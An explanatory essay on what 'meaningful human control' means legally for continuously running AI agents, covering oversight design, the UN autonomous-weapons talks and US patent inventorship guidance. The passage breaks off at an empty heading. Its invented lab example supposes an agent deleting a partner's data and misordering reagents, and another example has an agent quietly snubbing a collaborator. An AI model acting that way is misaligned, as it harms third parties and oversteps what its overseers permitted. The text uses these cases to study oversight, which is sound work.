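# What "meaningful human control" means in law for AI agents that run continuously

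## Where the phrase comes from and how a continuously running agent works

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should keep enough control over an autonomous system that its behavior responds to human reasons and can be traced to a responsible person. Campaigners introduced the phrase in the debate over weapons that select their own targets. Philosophers and engineers then applied it to self-driving cars and surgical robots, and it is now used in debates about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking steps themselves, with tools such as code, browsers or payment accounts. The phrase has no agreed legal definition.

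That gap now matters in practice because agents run for hours, days or months with nobody approving each step, while patent, liability and regulatory law still depends on what a person did, decided or could have stopped. Authorities have been slow to say how much human involvement is enough. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), for example, has declined to set a threshold for inventions.

### The agent's cycle

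Most current agents consist of a language model running in a loop. On each pass, the surrounding software gives the model the goal, the recent history and the result of the last step, such as a search result or an error message. The model produces the next step, and the software carries it out, for example by running code, sending an email or making a payment. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or somebody stops it.

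A chatbot works on similar machinery but waits after each answer, so the person reading the answer acts as a check on it, even if nobody planned it. Continuous deployment removes the wait. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group head who lets an agent handle her correspondence. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, dozens of items an hour. Few of these items matter much on their own. If she reviews every one, she is back to handling her own correspondence. If she looks only at the overall pattern, she may not discover until March that the agent has been snubbing a collaborator since January.

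Software can also work faster than dozens of items an hour. An agent that tests code or sifts data can take a step every few seconds, day and night, and run many such processes at once, so it soon takes more actions than anyone could read.

Delegation further separates the person from what the agents do. An agent with a large task may start other agents and give each one part of the work, with instructions that the person who set the task didn't write. A limit she typed at the start reaches these sub-agents only if the first agent passes it on or the software imposes it on all of them.

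Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that nobody has copied. A stop button prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

### Control before, during and after a run

Baum and colleagues divide a single run of an agent into specification, action and inspection, and a person can exercise control in each phase.

Before the run, the person deploying the agent writes the goal, grants permissions (which files, which accounts) and sets budgets of money, time or computing power. Permissions differ from instructions because they don't depend on the agent's compliance. For example, a payment card with a $5,000 limit caps spending even if the agent ignores an instruction not to spend more than that.

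During the run, people usually distinguish between a person in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, and a person on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Many arrangements mix the two. The agent works alone until it meets a condition someone set in advance, such as a payment above a certain sum or high uncertainty, and then it must stop and ask. After the run, or at intervals during a long one, the person reads the logs, reverses what she can and rewrites the instructions. How much she can reverse depends mostly on what she set up beforehand, especially backups.

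Baum and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of what a supervisor of automation does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. Monitoring is the hardest part for people to keep up, because attention drifts and oddities come to look normal. It is also the least practical part when an agent runs continuously, because close monitoring removes the autonomy that was the reason for using the agent. Baum and colleagues therefore want to shift more of the work to planning, teaching and learning, and to have supervisors intervene live only when conditions set in advance are met.

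This argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and its weak point is that it relies on foresight, since a person can write rules only for the problems she thinks of. A manager can make up for this with a human subordinate by asking whether he sees why something matters and correcting him if he doesn't. A user can ask an agent the same question and get a fluent answer, but, as Baum and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the conversation changes what the agent is disposed to do afterwards. They conclude that the user has to spell out in advance the plans and values that a human colleague would have absorbed on the job, which is a lot to ask of someone who bought an agent to save time.

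### A phrase from the weapons debate

Soldiers and diplomats met the same difficulty earlier. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapon systems, according to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*. (Their own introduction credits the concept to two Delft philosophers who published five years later, but Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, also places the origin in the weapons debate, with Article 36.)

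The US Department of Defense already used different wording. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that a person is directing the machine while it runs, whereas a commander can exercise judgment hours earlier, when she decides to launch. "Appropriate" also lets the amount of judgment depend on the circumstances. Other wordings followed, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has listed "significant control" and "effective control" alongside the American phrase.

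By 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" was central to United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the drafting on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). By December 2025 the group had provisionally settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's running draft, *Rolling text* (2025), accompanies that phrase with a list of measures. It says states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a system can undertake alone. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without a human, and that it can shut down or be shut down in good time. Apart from the limits on targets, these measures look much like the settings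 of a business agent, with a task, an expiry date, a list of accounts, a cap on transactions and an off switch.

None of these measures requires a person to be involved at the moment of firing, and the states disagreed about whether that is necessary. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation at which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, raised the issue. He asked whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a system selects and engages its targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance beforehand.

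Delegates were still arguing about this in the last week of the group's mandate, which ended in early September 2026. Under one proposal, people would keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to contradict the very notion of autonomy, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate added that it was also unworkable for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean ongoing control. It preferred "control and human judgment", and held that judgment could go into design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Bangladesh feared that if control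 could be indirect, human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural".

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) drew what seems the most useful distinction for thinking about agents. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that the law of war requires control over a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. By analogy, a person may leave an agent alone for a week and still control its effects, if its permissions limit what it can affect. Someone who approves every step may have very little control if she does not understand what she is approving.

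### Where the talks stand, and why there is no definition

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though the meeting stopped the clock and finished in the early hours of the 5th. The report affirms that compliance with the law requires "control and human judgment", in the word order that Israel wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed this but objected that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. If the ICRC was right, this was a substantial loss, because its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the previous month, had treated testing and adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control.

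Even the words that survived do not bind anyone to much. Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations that it understood them to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control. A week later, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia agreed that human control matters but said each state should decide its forms and methods. The United States praised the paragraphs on the human element as a critical advance. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said more work was needed on matters including limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, which is also an unresolved question for agents.

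Before the Review Conference met in Geneva in November, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiations on a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028, and 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts' group instead has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it binds them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, but this was not enough because the conference decides by consensus.

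The consensus rule explains why there is no treaty, but not fully why thirteen years of talks have produced no definition, since states did agree on a description of the weapons themselves. The more likely reason is that any precise definition would have to specify when the human must act. Requiring human action during the attack may rule out air defences that states consider lawful and necessary. But if acting beforehand is enough, a commander who sets the parameters and walks away may meet the standard, and the states that pressed for human control would have gained little. A vague phrase lets both camps keep their positions. Liu and Xu see some merit in this, because supporters and critics of autonomy can share the goal while disputing the mechanism, but they concede that the vagueness makes the phrase hard to use in legislation.

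In the weapons literature, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Calvert summarises, distinguish three kinds of human control instead of requiring the same kind for every system. In boxed autonomy, a human confines the system to an operational box. In denied autonomy, a human controls every critical event. In supervised autonomy, humans watch throughout and intervene if necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini later added if-then rules for choosing which kind a system needs, based on its mission, where it operates and how it operates. The scheme transfers to agents fairly easily. Within one deployment, a company might box an agent's data analysis, require approval for its payments and supervise its emails.

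### Tracking and tracing

Meanwhile, philosophers tried to supply the theory that the diplomats lacked. The best-known attempt was made in 2018 by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. From that account they derived two conditions for meaningful human control over a machine.

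The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do, to be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it, and to know that they are in that position.

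A self-driving car can fail either condition. In an example that Baum and colleagues take from Giulio Mecacci, the car's owner wants to get home safely rather than quickly. The car slows, merges and yields to pedestrians correctly but still does not serve that plan, perhaps because it chooses a fast mountain road in winter. It fails the tracking condition because it responds to what philosophers call proximal reasons, those close to the single manoeuvre, but not to the distal one, the purpose of the trip.

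Now suppose the car takes the slow road, as she would wish, but its cameras work badly in fog. The engineers know this but do not know that the company sells the car in foggy valleys. The sales managers know where the car is sold but know nothing about its cameras. The owner knows neither. Because no one person knows enough to answer for the car, tracing fails even if she gets home unharmed.

Neither of the theory's conditions requires anyone to touch the system while it runs, so a well-prepared agent could in principle satisfy both over months of unattended work. A rule requiring approval of each action would not allow that. Baum and colleagues rely on this feature of the theory when they argue that the person who sets an agent's limits is answerable for what it does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The theory does not specify which reasons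 a system ought to track, or whose. Both conditions can also be met to varying degrees, whereas a court usually has to give a yes-or-no answer. Calvert describes attempts to score how far each person involved with an automated car can exercise meaningful control, but nobody has agreed on what score would be enough.

### The laboratory example

The following case is invented. A drug company runs an AI agent for 90 days. A scientist writes its goal and its limits before the start. She has a stop button, and once a week she reads a summary of what the agent has done. Nobody approves its individual steps. During the run the agent

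- (a) screens ten million molecules and surfaces three of them as promising;
- (b) orders reagents, the chemicals that the laboratory uses in its experiments, at a mistaken price;
- (c) rejects applicants for laboratory jobs;
- (d) deletes data belonging to a partner.

The scientist has some control before, during and after the run, which is more than many users of agents have. But even if she spent one second on each molecule and never slept, she could check only about 7.8 million of the 10 million in 90 days. She can examine only the three that the agent surfaced and whatever the summary contains about the other 9,999,997.

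The stop button makes her a person on the loop, but only while she is watching. An order the agent places just after one summary may arrive before she reads the next. A spending limit would block an order that is too large, but not a mistaken order within the limit. The stop button is also useless once data has been deleted. If the agent had only had permission to read the partner's files, it could not have deleted them, whatever it decided to do.

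Whether the tracking and tracing conditions are met also varies from one act to the next. When the agent screens molecules, it may follow the scientist's reasons closely, or it may just maximize a measure that she chose as a rough proxy for a useful drug. When it rejects applicants, it may do exactly what the company wants and still ignore reasons that the applicants could fairly expect to count. For tracing, the scientist is probably well placed to answer for the chemistry, but she may not know that the agent could delete a partner's files. The developer, the company that built the agent, may have known that it could delete files but never have heard of the partner. The same person, with the same button and weekly summary, can therefore satisfy the tracing condition for (a) and fail it for (d).

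## Why the US patent office set no threshold of human contribution

Under US patent law, the inventor is whoever thought of the invention, so a person can run a research project and answer for everything it does without being the inventor of what it produces. The USPTO issued guidance in February 2024 and November 2025 on how this rule applies when an AI system contributed to the idea. Neither version specifies how much human contribution is enough, and the second has even less detail on the question than the first.

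### The case that left the question open

Both versions start from the Federal Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). That court hears patent appeals nationwide, so its reading of the Patent Act is final unless the Supreme Court overrules it. In July 2019, Stephen Thaler, who builds AI systems, applied for patents on a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". He named his program DABUS as the sole inventor and, in place of the inventor's last name, wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. The law requires inventors to swear an oath, so he submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document that purported to assign DABUS's rights to himself.

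The office treated the applications as incomplete because they named no human inventor. Thaler sued, and lost both in the district court and on appeal. The appeals court based its decision on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute normally means a human being, and the judges found nothing in the Act to suggest otherwise. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself" or "herself", never "itself". Thaler also argued that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage innovation, but the court thought policy arguments could not override the text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

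The European Patent Office's Board of Appeal and appellate courts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand also refused him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026). South Africa granted a patent, but its law neither defines "inventor" nor requires the patent office to examine the substance of an application.

The American decision is narrower than its fame suggests. Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and the office didn't dispute this. The court took it as given, so it never had to decide how much human contribution is enough. The judges wrote that they were not deciding "whether inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI" can receive patents. An applicant who simply wants a patent will name a human, and then it matters whether that person contributed enough.

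### Conception and joint inventors

Courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The wording comes from an 1890 treatise, and the Federal Circuit relied on it in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), the case the USPTO cites most on this point. The idea must be a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. Conception is complete when the idea is so clear in the inventor's mind that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

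Reduction to practice means making an invention or showing that it works. Doing only this does not make someone an inventor, so an engineer who builds a pump from someone else's full description has not invented the pump.

Often several people share in an invention and no single one of them had the whole idea. For such cases the Federal Circuit set out three requirements in *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which patent lawyers call the Pannu factors. Each joint inventor must

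1. contribute in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant when measured against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these factors is not an inventor. The rule about the pump still generally applies, because the first factor's mention of reduction to practice covers a narrow situation. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, a researcher sometimes can't have a definite idea of a compound until an experiment has produced it, so conception and reduction to practice happen together.

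### The 2024 guidance: a significant contribution

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the patent office to publish guidance on AI and inventorship within 120 days. The office had been collecting opinions since 2019. In the spring of 2023 it heard 32 speakers at two public sessions, and it received 69 written comments. The respondents disagreed about what AI systems could do. The American Intellectual Property Law Association thought that the core inventive concepts and decisions still came from humans. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought AI was becoming creative enough to produce patentable contributions when a human had only given it a problem.

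The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) accepted that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". The invention could still be patented, but only if at least one human had also made a significant contribution. To judge significance, the office used the Pannu factors. Courts generally apply these to two or more people, but the office reasoned that one person working with an AI system had to satisfy them too.

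The office applied this standard separately to each of a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. Someone working alone with AI had to contribute significantly to every claim. If no human had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it and could not fix the problem by naming another inventor. The office said there was "no bright-line test" for what counted as significant and that each case depended on its own facts. It cited *Fina Oil v. Ewen*, a 1997 decision in which the Federal Circuit had said much the same about joint inventors.

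The office did offer five guiding principles:

1. Using an AI system does not cancel a person's own contribution. If that contribution is significant, the person can be an inventor.
2. Recognizing a problem or having a general goal is not conception, so a person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor. The way a person constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution could, however, be a significant contribution.
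3. Reduction to practice is not enough on its own. Nor, necessarily, is recognizing that an AI system's output is an invention, especially if people in the field would see its use at once. Someone who significantly changes the output may be an inventor, and in certain situations so may someone who conducts a successful experiment with it.
4. Someone who develops an essential building block of an invention may be an inventor without taking part in every later step. This can include a person who designs, builds or trains an AI system to solve a specific problem.
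5. Maintaining "intellectual domination" over an AI system does not, on its own, make a person the inventor of what it creates. Owning or overseeing the system is not enough either.

Two sets of worked examples went with the principles. McCrackin (2024) describes the first in teaching slides. Two toy-company engineers, Ruth and Morgan, want a transaxle (a combined gearbox and axle) for a remote-controlled car. They ask an AI system to "create an original design for a transaxle for a model car", with a schematic and a description, and it does. Their prompt presents a problem but contributes nothing to the answer. In *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024), the USPTO blog post that announced the guidance, Vidal wrote that the examples showed that presenting a problem in this way was not enough to make someone an inventor.

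The other set concerned a cancer drug. The USPTO's *Example 2* assumes that the compounds are new and the AI systems hypothetical. Two researchers, Marisa and Naz, use a neural network to predict which compounds will bind most strongly, and synthesize the best candidates. They then alter a candidate's structure so that it binds more selectively, producing a new compound. The law firm Goodwin's *USPTO's New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) reports that Marisa and Naz are joint inventors of the altered compound and of the method that led to it. Goodwin concluded that applying an off-the-shelf model to a problem may not be enough for inventorship, but that modifying the model's output may be.

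Most of what people do with AI systems, such as refining a prompt twenty times or picking the best of fifty suggestions, falls between Ruth and Morgan's one-line request and Marisa and Naz's new chemistry. Under the principle about prompts, some of this could count, but the principle doesn't specify how much. In *New U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Inventions*, Summerfield and Valente (2024) complained that the office's guidance gave little certainty beyond what recent court decisions already provided.

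### Control is not invention

The fifth principle matters most for anyone hoping that control over an agent will settle who owns its discoveries. It rests on *In re VerHoef* (2018), a dispute about a dog harness. VerHoef recognized the problem of connecting the harness's cord to the dog's toes, and another person, Lamb, proposed the solution. VerHoef argued that he was the sole inventor because he had kept intellectual domination over the work. The Federal Circuit refused to endorse that language. It emphasized that the inventor is the person who conceives the invention, and that Lamb's idea was a significant contribution to it.

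VerHoef lost sole credit because Lamb deserved a share. But when an AI system has the idea, there is no other person to credit, so if the person in charge didn't conceive the invention, it has no inventor and nobody can patent it. The scientist in the laboratory example can't rely on her stop button and weekly summaries to prevent that.

The fourth principle, by contrast, favors recognizing a person as an inventor. The office took it from *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), a case about a cancer treatment that uses antibodies against a protein called PD-1. Two scientists, Freeman and Wood, had discovered that human tumors carry a partner protein, PD-L1, and that the two proteins interact to inhibit the immune response. The Federal Circuit held that these discoveries made them joint inventors of the treatment, even though they had not conceived of treating tumors with the antibodies.

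Taken together, the two cases make control over the process neither sufficient for inventorship nor necessary for it. An agent could meet the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions perfectly and still produce an invention that no human conceived. (Copyright is different here, since the US Copyright Office does ask about control over the output.)

The 2024 guidance does not use the phrase "meaningful human control." The closest the office came was to mention overseeing an AI system, which it said does not by itself make someone an inventor.

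### The 2025 notice: no separate standard

On 28 November 2025 the office, by then under Director John Squires, withdrew all of its 2024 guidance. The replacement, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), takes up two pages of the Federal Register, down from nine. Neither document uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The office also withdrew the principle about intellectual domination, although *VerHoef*, the decision behind it, is still a Federal Circuit precedent.

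Under Squires, the patent office rejected its earlier extension, under Vidal, of the *Pannu* factors to a person working with a machine. Those factors are a test for which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so when only one person uses AI, there is no joint inventorship to analyze. When two or more people work on an invention with AI, the factors apply among them just as they would without it. This seems the better reading of *Pannu*, because its third factor only makes sense if there are other, "real" inventors to whom someone might be explaining things.

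For the lone inventor, the office returned to the test of conception. It wrote, "There is no separate or modified standard for AI-assisted inventions." It likened AI systems to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases, and said that they may "provide services and generate ideas" while remaining tools. Conception requires the person to have known every element of the claimed invention clearly enough that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out. This depends on whether the person can describe the invention in detail, and the office called the inquiry "highly fact intensive".

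On paper this is a stricter test than the one it replaced. Under the 2024 guidance, a human could contribute significantly to a claim and leave the rest to the machine. The patent scholar Dennis Crouch objected in *USPTO’s “Don’t Ask, Don’t Tell” Policy* (2025) that this allowed patents on inventions that humans had not completely invented. Now a person apparently must have conceived the whole invention. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent attorneys, warn that inventors may have to prove in court that they conceived every element of every claim themselves.

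But the office also now gives less guidance on checking inventorship. It has long presumed that the people named on an application are the true inventors. In 2024 it nevertheless told examiners to evaluate the file and any outside evidence carefully and to reject claims to which no human had contributed enough. It also suggested that patent lawyers ask their clients whether and how they had used AI, and reminded applicants that they might have to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's contribution. The 2025 notice omits this guidance, although the general duty of candor behind the reminder still exists. The notice calls for rejection only when an application lists an AI system or another non-human as an inventor. It adds that the office will not accept a priority claim, which lets an applicant keep an earlier foreign filing date, if the foreign application names an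 AI tool as the sole inventor.

Rich and Borella found that the worked examples had also disappeared from the web page where the office had posted them. Applicants therefore lost the office's only published answers to particular cases, those of Ruth and Morgan and of Marisa and Naz.

### Did the office leave the matter open on purpose?

In 2024, the US patent office deliberately left open how much a human must contribute. It said that no bright-line test existed, called its approach "iterative", asked for comments, and expected to issue supplements as the technology and the case law developed. In its 2025 notice, the office refused to create a special rule for AI, on the premise that the courts' definition of conception already answers the question. The notice does not discuss how much control a person needs over an AI system, or reserve that issue for later.

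The office gave few reasons. In 2024 it relied on court decisions that treat inventorship as a question of fact. In 2025 it again relied on precedent, and cited the Patent Act in support of applying one standard to every invention. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), the alert that announced the new notice, added a political reason. The notice carries out President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which told agencies to review the previous administration's policies and make sure that they promote American leadership in AI.

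Rich and Borella attribute the revision mainly to politics. They point out that both versions of the guidance rely on the same Federal Circuit cases, so the administration had changed rather than the law. They compare the revision to a "point of emphasis" in sport, when the rules stay the same but referees enforce them differently. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the revision a significant policy shift. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether the change would make a practical difference.

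Politics probably explains why the office rescinded the 2024 guidance, but it can't explain why neither administration set a threshold. The better explanations for that are ones the office never presented as its reasons.

One reason is that a threshold would have had little value. The office's guidance lacks the force of law, which the 2024 version acknowledged in a disclaimer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that such documents do not bind courts hearing challenges to patents. If the office had announced that choosing among ten AI-generated designs was enough human contribution, a company that relied on this could still have lost its patent to a judge who disagreed, and would have been better off without the reassurance.

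Examiners also have no practical way to apply a threshold, because they see a description of the invention, not a history of how somebody came to it. Vidal wrote in her post that she expected it to become increasingly difficult to identify AI's part in an invention, so her office did not require applicants to disclose their use of AI. Examiners would raise inventorship only in the rare instance where the file or outside evidence gave them cause. She was explaining the decision on disclosure, and extending her reasoning to the lack of a threshold is an inference, but the two are connected because an office that doesn't collect prompts and logs can't measure whether a person's contribution meets a threshold.

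### What the critics want, and the reply

In *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, patent attorney Jonathan Platt says he thinks the new notice consists largely of truisms. He objects that the office removed the Pannu factors and offered little to replace them for distinguishing a human's invention from a machine's. The Congressional Research Service considers the new approach simpler, but arguably less clear when AI supplies some or all of the core idea. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* accepts that the notice is straightforward for a single inventor who uses AI as a tool, but argues that it ignores differences between AI models, on which conception in drug discovery may depend.

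It is unclear whether Ruth counts as the inventor if she works alone and studies the AI system's transaxle until she understands every gear. She then knows each element of the design and can describe it in detail, as the 2025 notice requires, but the idea did not form in her mind. Under the 2024 guidance, recognizing a good output was not necessarily enough. The new notice contains support for both answers. It repeats the rule that inventors may use the ideas of others, and quotes an 1853 Supreme Court decision that it made no difference whether Samuel Morse got his information from books or from conversation with experts. Ruth has a decent argument if an AI system is like a book, but not if it is like Lamb. The closest thing to an answer is a passage about plant patents, where the office says that an inventor must have contributed to creating the plant as well as appreciating that it was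 unique.

The notice leaves a second gap when Ruth works with Morgan. If she works alone, she must have conceived the entire invention. If they work together, the notice applies the Pannu factors to each of them, and these require only a significant contribution. Read literally, this would let two people patent a design that was mostly the machine's work, though neither could have done so alone. The Patent Act refers to the individuals who "collectively" invented something, which suggests that between them they must have conceived all of it, but the office doesn't address the point.

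Other critics worry mainly that nobody will apply the test. Crouch calls the policy "don't ask, don't tell". He thinks it all but repudiates *Thaler*, because an applicant need only find a human near the invention who is willing to sign the oath. He says the 2024 approach had conceptual problems but at least set a standard. PCMag's *US Patent Office* (2025) quotes a similar prediction from Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School. He suspects that applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions, that the office will let them, and that the patents will be vulnerable when somebody tries to enforce them.

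Defenders of the notice reply that a special test for AI would have no basis in statute. The Patent Act defines inventors as the individuals who invented something and sets no separate standard for people who used particular tools. The *Thaler* court had just refused to let policy arguments override that text, and an agency has even less freedom to do so. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes regulators and courts in 2025 as largely reaffirming existing legal frameworks rather than creating exceptions for AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that some of those affected welcomed the greater certainty.

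This argument is a good answer to anyone who wanted the office to invent a threshold, but a weaker one to Platt, who wanted help applying the existing test. Nothing in the statute prevented the office from rewriting its worked examples to fit the conception standard. The argument doesn't limit the courts either. Judges developed the definition of conception and the Pannu factors, neither of which is in the Act, and they could develop both further for AI. Congress could also amend the Act.

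So far neither has done so, and the November 2025 notice remains the office's position. Judges had still not ruled on the notice's approach in November 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody summarized in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). According to the report, defendants in patent suits will probably argue more often that an invention had no human inventor. Nixon Peabody reads a recent decision, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, to mean that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did invent. The firm advises making sure that every claim has at least one human inventor and keeping detailed records of what that person contributed.

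## Who is the inventor when an agent finds the invention unattended

In the laboratory example, the agent screened ten million molecules and picked out three while the scientist was doing something else. Under the conception standard, which the USPTO returned to in 2025, the drug company can patent all three only if a person formed the idea of each claimed invention in her own mind. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* describes almost the same case and reports that courts and patent boards have not yet ruled consistently on whether directing such a search counts as conception.

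Who the inventor is depends partly on what the company claims. If the molecules are new, the company will probably claim the compounds themselves, which requires that someone conceived their structures. If the molecules are already known, as the one in the leading case was, the company can claim only something new about them, such as using one to treat a particular disease.

### The AZT case

In mid-1984 scientists discovered that a retrovirus, now called HIV, causes AIDS. The drug company Burroughs Wellcome began looking for a treatment by testing compounds on two mouse retroviruses. The Federal Circuit recounts in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994) that Janet Rideout, who worked for the company, selected AZT and several other compounds for testing on 29 October 1984. Chemists already knew AZT's structure and how to make it. Her colleague Martha St. Clair found that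 it was active against both mouse viruses at low concentrations. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application on using AZT to treat people with HIV, including the doses.

The company had not tested AZT on HIV. Samuel Broder's group at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worked with the live virus, so on 4 February the company sent him a sample labeled only "Compound S". Hiroaki Mitsuya, also at the NIH, tested it in mid-February and found that it worked. Broder telephoned the company with the result on 20 February.

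Barr and Novopharm, which wanted to sell generic AZT, later argued that the NIH scientists were coinventors because Burroughs Wellcome had only hoped AZT would work until the scientists tested it against HIV. They admitted that their products would otherwise infringe the patents. Barr had taken a license from the government, which it said owned the NIH scientists' share.

The Federal Circuit rejected this argument for five of the six patents. It held that an inventor need not know that her invention will work, and that her reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant. The judges acknowledged that the NIH scientists were more than a "pair of hands", since very few other people could have interpreted the tests. But the testing was brief and only confirmed what the company's draft already described, so it was part of reduction to practice.

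The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Broder had reported in July 1985, after the first study in patients, that the count could rise. Nothing in the record stated that the company's team had thought of this earlier. The trial judge considered the rise an obvious result of stopping the virus, but the Federal Circuit said the named inventors must actually have had the idea, even if a skilled person could have thought of it. The evidence on that was mixed, and Broder testified that before the study nobody knew whether T-cells could recover, so the court sent that patent back for further proceedings. Judge Alan Lourie dissented on this point because he thought the rise inevitably resulted from a treatment the company had already invented.

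The decision helps the scientist in one respect, since she doesn't need to have believed that any of the three molecules would work. But Rideout selected AZT before the company tested it on the mouse viruses, and her team had settled on it by the time of the HIV test. The scientist hadn't chosen any molecule when the agent's run began. She can't make up for that by showing that any competent chemist would have thought of the same molecule.

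### Plans, solutions and trial and error

The AZT case also shows how a solution differs from "a general goal or research plan". Treating AIDS was a goal, and testing antiviral compounds until one stopped HIV would have been a plan. Giving AZT to patients in specified doses was a solution, and the draft described it well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out.

The requirements are stricter for a new compound, whose inventor must know both its chemical structure and a working method of making it. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) and *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), people claimed to have conceived DNA that encodes human proteins before they knew its sequence. The Federal Circuit found no conception until experiments revealed the sequence, because knowing what a compound does is not enough to establish conception.

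Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. An early example is *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), in which two rivals claimed the use of two known compounds as insecticides. For one of the compounds, neither rival knew which insects it might kill or how to apply it until tests succeeded. In the AZT case, the court refused to extend the rule to every invention in an unpredictable field, as Barr and Novopharm wanted. An experiment completes the conception only if the idea was incomplete beforehand, for example when the inventor got results by "what amounts to trial and error", in the words of a 1962 decision.

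An agent's screen is large-scale trial and error. These cases therefore make it hard for the scientist to argue that she conceived the molecules before the run, but they may help her argue that she conceived them afterwards. If the agent is laboratory equipment, as the USPTO now treats AI systems, then its screen was her experiment, and she conceived each molecule when she read its structure in the weekly summary. But unlike a test tube, an agent may both design the experiment and interpret the results.

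### Four ways to use the agent

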